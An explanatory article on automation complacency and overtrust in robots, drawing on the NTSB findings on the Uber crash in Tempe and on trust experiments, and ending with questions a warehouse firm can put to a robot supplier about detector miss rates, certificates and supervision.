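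The operator looked down for about five seconds, during which the car travelled roughly 100 metres. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It gave her distraction as the probable cause, but also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that usually works. The board blamed Uber for failing to recognise and control this risk. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had cut the crew of each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

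The NTSB found that the operator spent 34 per cent of her time in the car glancing at her phone (SiliconANGLE, 2019). A supervisor who looks away that often can catch at most 66 per cent of failures that occur at random moments. If a machine did something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, she could at best reduce the rate to once in about 2,900 hours, still far from one in a million hours.

### What helps people judge a robot

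A screen could show the detector's confidence as a percentage beside each person it finds, and the integrator could test whether the percentages are accurate. Out of 1,000 detections marked 90 per cent, about 900 should be real people. But the screen would show no percentage for someone the detector misses completely. A lamp that turns amber in dim light or when the lens is dirty would be more useful, because it would warn packers about the conditions in which misses are common. Packers might still ignore it. In *Who Should I Believe?*, people overtrusted the robot whether it communicated with a low or a high level of transparency.

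Explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran a simulated evacuation in which a robot that had already made mistakes pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. They varied the robot's message among 240 people and compared the results with an earlier group that saw no message:

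| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12 per cent |
| Asks the person to follow | 22 per cent |
| Adds that it is a robot | 25 per cent |
| Adds that it is an emergency robot | 32 per cent |
| Adds that it knows the closest exit | 44 per cent |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than no message, so the effect of the empty explanation ("because I am a robot") could be chance. The most persuasive message, that the robot knew the closest exit, is more worrying because both exits were equally far away, so it gave nobody a good reason to follow the robot. In a second experiment, a longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation, which may be too long a delay for someone standing beside a moving robot arm.

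Seeing a robot fail during training lowers trust at first, but most of the effect can fade quickly. Before the imaginary safari, Ullrich and colleagues showed some participants a video of the feeder working and others a video of it failing. Initial trust was 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second, but after one week of good performance it was 7.6 and 6.8. Which video people saw had no significant effect on how often they checked the robot or how many cats died. The effect of a single failure demonstration on a packer's first day would probably fade as quickly. Regular refreshers, using a dummy hand that the detector is known to miss, might work better, although these experiments didn't test repetition.

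People need to know a robot's limits, but knowing them is not always enough. Some of the Georgia Tech volunteers followed a robot they had been warned about, and the NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the automated system as a factor in the Tempe crash. The integrator should therefore build limits into the workplace where it can. For example, a solid back on a shelf prevents a packer from reaching through it, even if she has forgotten the briefing.

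After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. The NTSB approved of these changes, although nobody measured how much each one helped. Of the three, only the braking doesn't depend on a person paying attention.

### What a buyer should ask to see

A warehouse firm that buys the finished robot from the integrator has to decide before its staff have used it. Demonstrations have the most influence at that stage, as the feeding experiment showed. The National Academies note that buyers and regulators in lower-risk industries commonly accept demonstrations and testimonials as grounds for confidence, but that this approach generally doesn't suit safety-critical systems.

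A faultless demonstration can be very weak evidence. A detector that misses one person in five has an 11 per cent chance of finding ten people in a row, so a supplier who films seven attempts at this is more likely than not to get a perfect one. Even if the buyer chooses the scenes and watches every attempt, 20 detections in a row are consistent with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent.

Certificates can also mislead people who trust the institution behind them, because a certificate applies only to the functions, conditions and software version that the assessor examined. Lee and See observe that people similarly trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession.

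The buyer should ask more specific questions. Each answer can then serve as what Shen calls a behaviour certificate, which pairs evidence with a conclusion about what the robot will do.

| Question | A good answer | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the arm if the AI gives the worst possible command? | A diagram of the scanner, controller and brakes, their integrity level, and a live test with the detector unplugged | Letting people walk where the scanner covers them, but not reach in above its plane |
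| How often did the detector miss people, by posture, clothing and light? | Raw counts for an identified version, such as no misses in 3,000 varied encounters | Relying on it to miss fewer than one person in 1,000 under those conditions, with another safeguard behind it |
| When does it fail? | A written list of known failures and assumptions of use, with recordings | Setting work rules and barriers for those cases; a blank list justifies nothing |
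| What did the certifier examine itself? | The full inspection report, with its exclusions | Relying on the parts and the version examined |
| What has gone wrong at other sites, and over how many hours? | Incidents and near misses, hours worked, and how staff recorded them | With 300,000 complete and comparable hours and no dangerous failure, a claim of less than one in 100,000 hours |
| What happens when the software changes? | Advance notice, repeated tests and the option to keep the old version | Continued reliance after an update that passes the tests |
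| What must our staff do to stay safe? | A short list of tasks, with measured results from ordinary shifts | Counting on staff only as far as those results support |

The last question matters most if the answer is that someone must watch the robot. The buyer should then ask how quickly that person noticed staged failures after several uneventful hours, rather than in the first ten minutes of a trial. Without that measurement, the buyer should treat the robot as unsupervised.

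The buyer should also repeat some of the tests in its own aisles, without telling the supplier in advance which scenes it will use. On a larger scale, the National Academies recommend that an independent, publicly funded body publish test results, collect reports of accidents and near misses, and keep changing its tests so that developers can't design a system just to pass them. A small warehouse firm could then look up a robot's record instead of persuading the supplier to share it.
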